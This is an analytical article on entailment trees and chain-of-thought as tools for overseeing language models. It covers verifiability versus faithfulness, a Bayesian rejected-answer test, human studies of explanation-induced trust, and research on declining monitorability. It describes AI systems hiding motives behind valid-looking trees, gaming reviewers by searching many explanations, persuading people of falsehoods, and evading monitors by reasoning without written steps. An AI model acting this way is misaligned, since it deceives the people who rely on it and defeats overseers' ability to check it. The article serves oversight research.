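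Even when the premises are sound and the selector isn't biased toward a particular answer, each step takes place inside a language model. FaiRR's composer receives a rule and a fact and writes a conclusion, but the tree shows only these inputs and the output. This matters little on rule puzzles, where Creswell and Shanahan's inference model wrote the right conclusion at least 99.9% of the time when given the right premises. On EntailmentBank, it did so 64% of the time, according to an automatic measure of similarity to the annotators' conclusions. Some of the other conclusions may have been acceptable, but the tree doesn't show why the model wrote one conclusion rather than another.

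Leaves supplied by a model are just as opaque. In a hypothetical conversation written by Tafjord and colleagues, Entailer tells a user that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user can find and correct the false premise, which is an advantage over a bare answer, but can't learn from the tree why the model treated it as true. In Enström and colleagues' SIP-BART, a conventional program applies each rule, so that part of the process is no longer opaque, but this works only when the rules have a fixed form the program can handle.

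## Deciding how much to rely on a tree when overseeing a model

Even when a system computes its answer from a tree, the tree doesn't show why the model chose those premises. An overseer who only needs to know whether Charlie is quiet can check the tree without knowing how the model produced it. But checking the tree isn't enough to predict how the model will answer the next hundred puzzles, because the same tree could accompany careful inference or a shortcut that will soon fail.

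### Checking one answer

A mathematical proof is just as good if its author found it while trying to justify a hunch, and the same is true of the full Charlie tree. Even if a system picked "quiet" by tossing a coin and then searched for a tree to match, the tree shows that Charlie is quiet as long as its leaves are all in the source and every step is strictly valid.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes this argument for AI explanations in general. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they note that people often solve a problem by intuition and justify the answer afterwards. The justification is unfaithful, but other people can still check it. The weights of a large linear model (a formula that adds up many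 weighted factors) faithfully describe how it makes a prediction, but nobody could work through them to check whether the prediction is right.

Their main example is an AI system that reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Following the path takes much less time than solving the maze, so a person can accept the good answers and work only on the bad ones. If the path runs through a wall, the system's argument has failed, but the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, a broken tree for "Charlie is quiet" doesn't show that he isn't quiet.

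Fok and Weld support their view with 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They checked each result for complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The teams achieved it in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

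The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. Most of the 24 explanations showed only which inputs had influenced a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. An entailment tree is more like the path through the maze, because a reader who can check every step can use it to verify the answer.

### Understanding the model

Suppose a company asks a model which of two suppliers to use. The model recommends supplier A and writes a tree with three premises: A is cheaper, A delivers faster, and the company should use whichever supplier is cheaper and faster. The premises are true and the conclusion follows. But the model favours A because A is a customer of the model's developer. If B were cheaper, the model would still recommend A and would write a tree about A's reliability instead.

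The company got good advice this time, and checking the tree would confirm that. But the tree would not reveal the model's bias or help predict its next recommendation. To find the bias, an overseer could swap the two suppliers' prices and delivery times and see whether the recommendation changes.

Correcting a model through its tree also requires that the tree affect the model's answers. If Entailer's user corrected the premise that copper is magnetic, a model that had reached its answer about pennies in some other way might keep that answer, as models often did when Somov and colleagues edited the models' checklists.

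Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will generalize. Their argument is about isolated decisions, so it doesn't conflict with the case for faithfulness. The table shows what each task requires of a tree.

| What the overseer wants to do | What the tree needs | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one answer | True leaves and valid steps | Check the leaves against independent sources and look for gaps in the steps |
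| Predict answers to similar questions | Faithfulness, on those questions too | Change the facts and see whether the answers change as the tree implies |
| Find a hidden motive | Faithfulness, with no important cause left out | Vary the suspected motive and keep the relevant facts the same |
| Correct the model by editing a step | An answer that depends on that step | Edit the step and see whether the answer follows |

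### Why a tree's origin can matter for a single answer

The comparison between entailment trees and mathematical proofs fails when the steps are loose. For example, a one-step tree might conclude that Pip can fly because Pip is a bird and birds can fly. This is a good step by EntailmentBank's standard, because a person would typically make the inference. But if Pip is a penguin, the conclusion is false, even though both premises still seem acceptable as ordinary English.

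Leaving out a fact can't undermine a strictly valid argument, because the premises guarantee the conclusion, but it matters a great deal in a loose one. A model that weighs the evidence before answering has some chance of including the fact that Pip is a penguin, while a search for the best tree supporting "Pip can fly" will tend to leave it out.

Small gaps in individual steps also add up. Suppose a tree has three steps, and each holds in 90% of the cases where someone might use the tree. If the exceptions are independent, all three hold in about 73% of cases (0.9³). In the worst case, where the exceptions never overlap, all three hold in only 70%. A reader who finds each step reasonable may feel much more confident than that.

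Most of the human-written explanations that Valentino and colleagues examined weren't strictly valid, so an overseer who rejected every tree with a gap would probably reject many trees for correct answers. But tolerating gaps makes it easier for a system to produce an acceptable tree for an answer it has already chosen.

A good case for a false claim can also convince people. Across four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

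Other results were less bleak. Arguing against a theory produced more of the largest changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it. A conversation also gives a model more opportunities to persuade than a tree does, since the reader of a tree can go back over each premise. But the experiments are a good reason not to assume that a false answer will come with an obviously bad argument.

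### Asking for trees for the rejected answers

An overseer can estimate how much an acceptable tree is worth by finding out how often wrong answers get one. The test needs questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face in use:

1. Have the system write a tree for every answer option, with the same time and number of attempts for each.
2. Hide which option the system prefers.
3. Have reviewers accept or reject each tree, checking both the leaves and the steps.
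4. Calculate r, the share of right answers with an accepted tree, and w, the share of wrong answers with one.

When a reviewer later accepts a tree for a new answer, Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the answer is right:

odds after = odds before × r / w

Suppose the overseer starts out 70% confident in the model's answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. If 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones get an accepted tree, acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises confidence to about 78%. If 90% of right answers still get an accepted tree but only 10% of wrong ones do, acceptance multiplies the odds by 9 and raises confidence to about 95%.

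A tree's value as evidence depends on what the system could have written for the other answers. Nobody can learn that by reading the tree more closely, because it might be word for word the same whether or not the system could have written equally convincing trees for those answers.

Rejecting a tree also changes the odds, multiplying them by (1 − r) / (1 − w). This lowers 70% confidence to about 37% in the first case and 21% in the second.

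The overseer can learn more by asking for rival trees on the new question itself. Suppose there are four options, the overseer gives the model's choice a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, and the reviewer accepts the tree for the model's choice. The table shows how confident the overseer should then be, depending on how many of the three rival trees the reviewer also accepts. (It assumes that the reviewer judges each tree independently.)

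| Rival trees accepted | Confidence if w = 60% | Confidence if w = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 87% |
| 2 | 76% | 78% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |

If the trees for all four answers pass review, the overseer has learned nothing about which answer is right, however good the trees are. If only the tree for the model's answer passes, that is strong evidence that the answer is right, even if the reviewer is fairly lenient.

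Fok and Weld make a similar suggestion with another maze, in which the AI system has to find the closest of three exits. A path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other exits are further away. They predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to every exit, but they haven't tested this.

Several things can make the test misleading, most importantly the choice of wrong answers. Exam questions often include silly options, and reviewers will reject most of the trees for those. The wrong answers that matter are the ones the model would choose, and their trees are likely to be more convincing. An overseer should therefore calculate w separately for questions the model gets wrong, using the model's own wrong answers.

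A strong system may get a low w by writing poor trees for options it rates as unlikely. One remedy is to have a different model write the rival trees. Small samples also make w imprecise. If reviewers accept 5 of 50 trees for wrong answers, the estimated w is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With r at 90%, acceptance could multiply the odds by between 4 and 27.

Finally, w depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose reviewers accept each tree for a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the system writes ten trees and shows only the one reviewers are most likely to accept. If it predicts their decisions perfectly and those decisions are independent, a wrong answer will get an accepted tree 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Right answers will nearly always get one, so r / w falls from 9 to about 1.5. The overseer is back to 78% confidence, although the reviewers are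 just as careful as before. A w measured on a system's first attempts therefore doesn't apply if the system later chooses from many trees.

### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

Measuring w requires people to review trees generated for wrong answers, which they weren't asked to do in the human evaluations of Entailer and ProoFVer. The most relevant experiments use free-text explanations.

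In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims and saw one kind of help. The claims, half of them false, came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool other players. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given relevant Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

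| What people saw with the claim | GPT-3.5's verdict was right | GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |

Explanations helped people when they were correct and harmed their judgment when they were wrong. Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with the Wikipedia passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. For oversight, the last column matters more than overall accuracy or speed, because an overseer is there to catch the model's errors.

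People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave details that supported it. Reviewers of entailment trees should be able to catch such errors, but they may miss a leaf the model made up. When asked to support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth. The argument is otherwise fine, and a reader can't find the mistake without looking up the ranking.

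Showing arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points (from 35% to 56%) when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points (from 87% to 73%) when the verdict was right. If those figures held for other models, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only when the model was wrong more than 40% of the time (14 / (14 + 21)). It could still be worthwhile for a more accurate model if accepting a wrong answer were much worse than rejecting a right one.

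GPT-3.5 sometimes supported the true verdict even when the researchers asked it to argue for the other one, and people used this as a clue. An overseer looks for the same clue in the rejected-answer test, but it depends on the model's inability to argue convincingly for the wrong side, so a model that writes better may not provide it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a model trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1, and harder questions, taken from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, who knew some science and maths but would struggle to solve the problems. Their position resembled that of someone overseeing a model more capable than they are. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each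 correct judgment.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall scores. The last column is the ratio r / w from the rejected-answer test, applied to people's decisions about answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
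| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 1.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 1.4 |

All the ratios are low. If an overseer began with 70% confidence in an answer, learning that someone accepted it after reading an argument for it would raise that confidence only to about 75%. The ratio is almost the same in the study by Si and colleagues, where people accepted 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones. The invented case in which 60% of wrong answers pass is therefore not especially pessimistic, at least for free text and non-expert readers.

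In Palod and colleagues' study, people judged answers with 60.4% accuracy whether they read the full reasoning or arguments for and against the answer. Those who read only the argument for it scored 58.3%, a difference of about four judgments out of 200. These results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The mistakes did differ, because the full reasoning led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, while the arguments for and against made them more willing to reject the wrong ones.

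They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, it was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%), which contradicts their statement that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. One-sided arguments did increase a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

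Entailment trees might produce better results than these, because a reviewer can consider one step at a time and look up each leaf, which is harder with a paragraph of fluent text. But the tidy format might make a bad argument look more rigorous. Running the rejected-answer test with the same arguments written as trees and as paragraphs would show which effect is stronger.

### Written reasoning as an oversight signal

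As well as relying on human readers, developers use language models as monitors to check another model's actions and chain of thought for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Chain of thought can be valuable evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. On a hard enough task, a model needs more sequential steps than it can complete internally before writing its next word, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too.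 Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several competing AI companies, recommend further investment in this kind of monitoring but warn that it is imperfect and may not last.

More recent findings suggest that models are already becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures, which are how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder.

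Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was more optimistic, because its researchers had found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text and got worse at it with further training after the initial stage. The newer results show that whether this holds depends on how developers train their models. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also reveals less about its misbehaviour in its chain of thought than earlier models did.

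UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One result, described in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), bears directly on entailment trees. GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

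### What carries over from chain of thought to trees

The argument that models need to write down their reasoning applies to a tree only if the question is too hard for the model to answer without one. A model that can solve maths problems that take a student 40 minutes, without writing anything down, doesn't need a three-step EntailmentBank tree to answer a question about astronauts. As models improve, they will be able to answer more questions without a tree, so a finding that one model relies on its trees may not hold for its successor.

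Trees can also leave out information that a chain of thought may contain. A monitor might find a plan to deceive the user in a chain of thought because the model was using the text to work out what to do. If a model recommended supplier A for a hidden reason, it might mention that reason in its chain of thought but not in a tree about prices and delivery times. An overseer who saw only the tree would therefore miss some of the most useful evidence.

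Training can make this worse. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists ways chain of thought could stop being informative, including accidental leaks of the reasoning into the process that grades a model's output. Trees are usually graded deliberately, since they are part of the output and developers often train models to write trees that match human examples or score well with a verifier. If the score depends only on how good the tree looks, training will make the tree look better whether or not the model uses it.

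Another requirement carries over in a misleading form. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that monitoring a chain of thought can add something only if the chain carries information about the output that the prompt doesn't already provide. In symbols, the conditional mutual information must be greater than zero:

I(Z; O | X) > 0

Here X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. The quantity measures how much Z reduces a monitor's uncertainty about O, given X. A tree for a science question nearly always meets this condition because its root states the answer. This would be true even if the model had written the tree after choosing the answer, so the condition can't distinguish a tree that produced the answer from one that only repeats it.

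The same problem would affect a promising training method described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), which rewards models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and in ordinary models it made the reasoning more relevant to the answer. If a developer applied it unchanged to entailment trees, a model could earn the reward by stating its answer in the root. The developer would at least have to calculate the reward without the root and any other node that gives away the answer.

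Trees make answers easier to check. Each step names its premises, so a reviewer or a separate model can examine that step on its own, as NLProofS's verifier does. This works even if the model didn't need to write the tree to reach its answer, and it would still work if chain of thought became useless for monitoring. An overseer could therefore keep using trees to check answers while relying on the model's actions, private reasoning and internal activity to find out what the model is doing.
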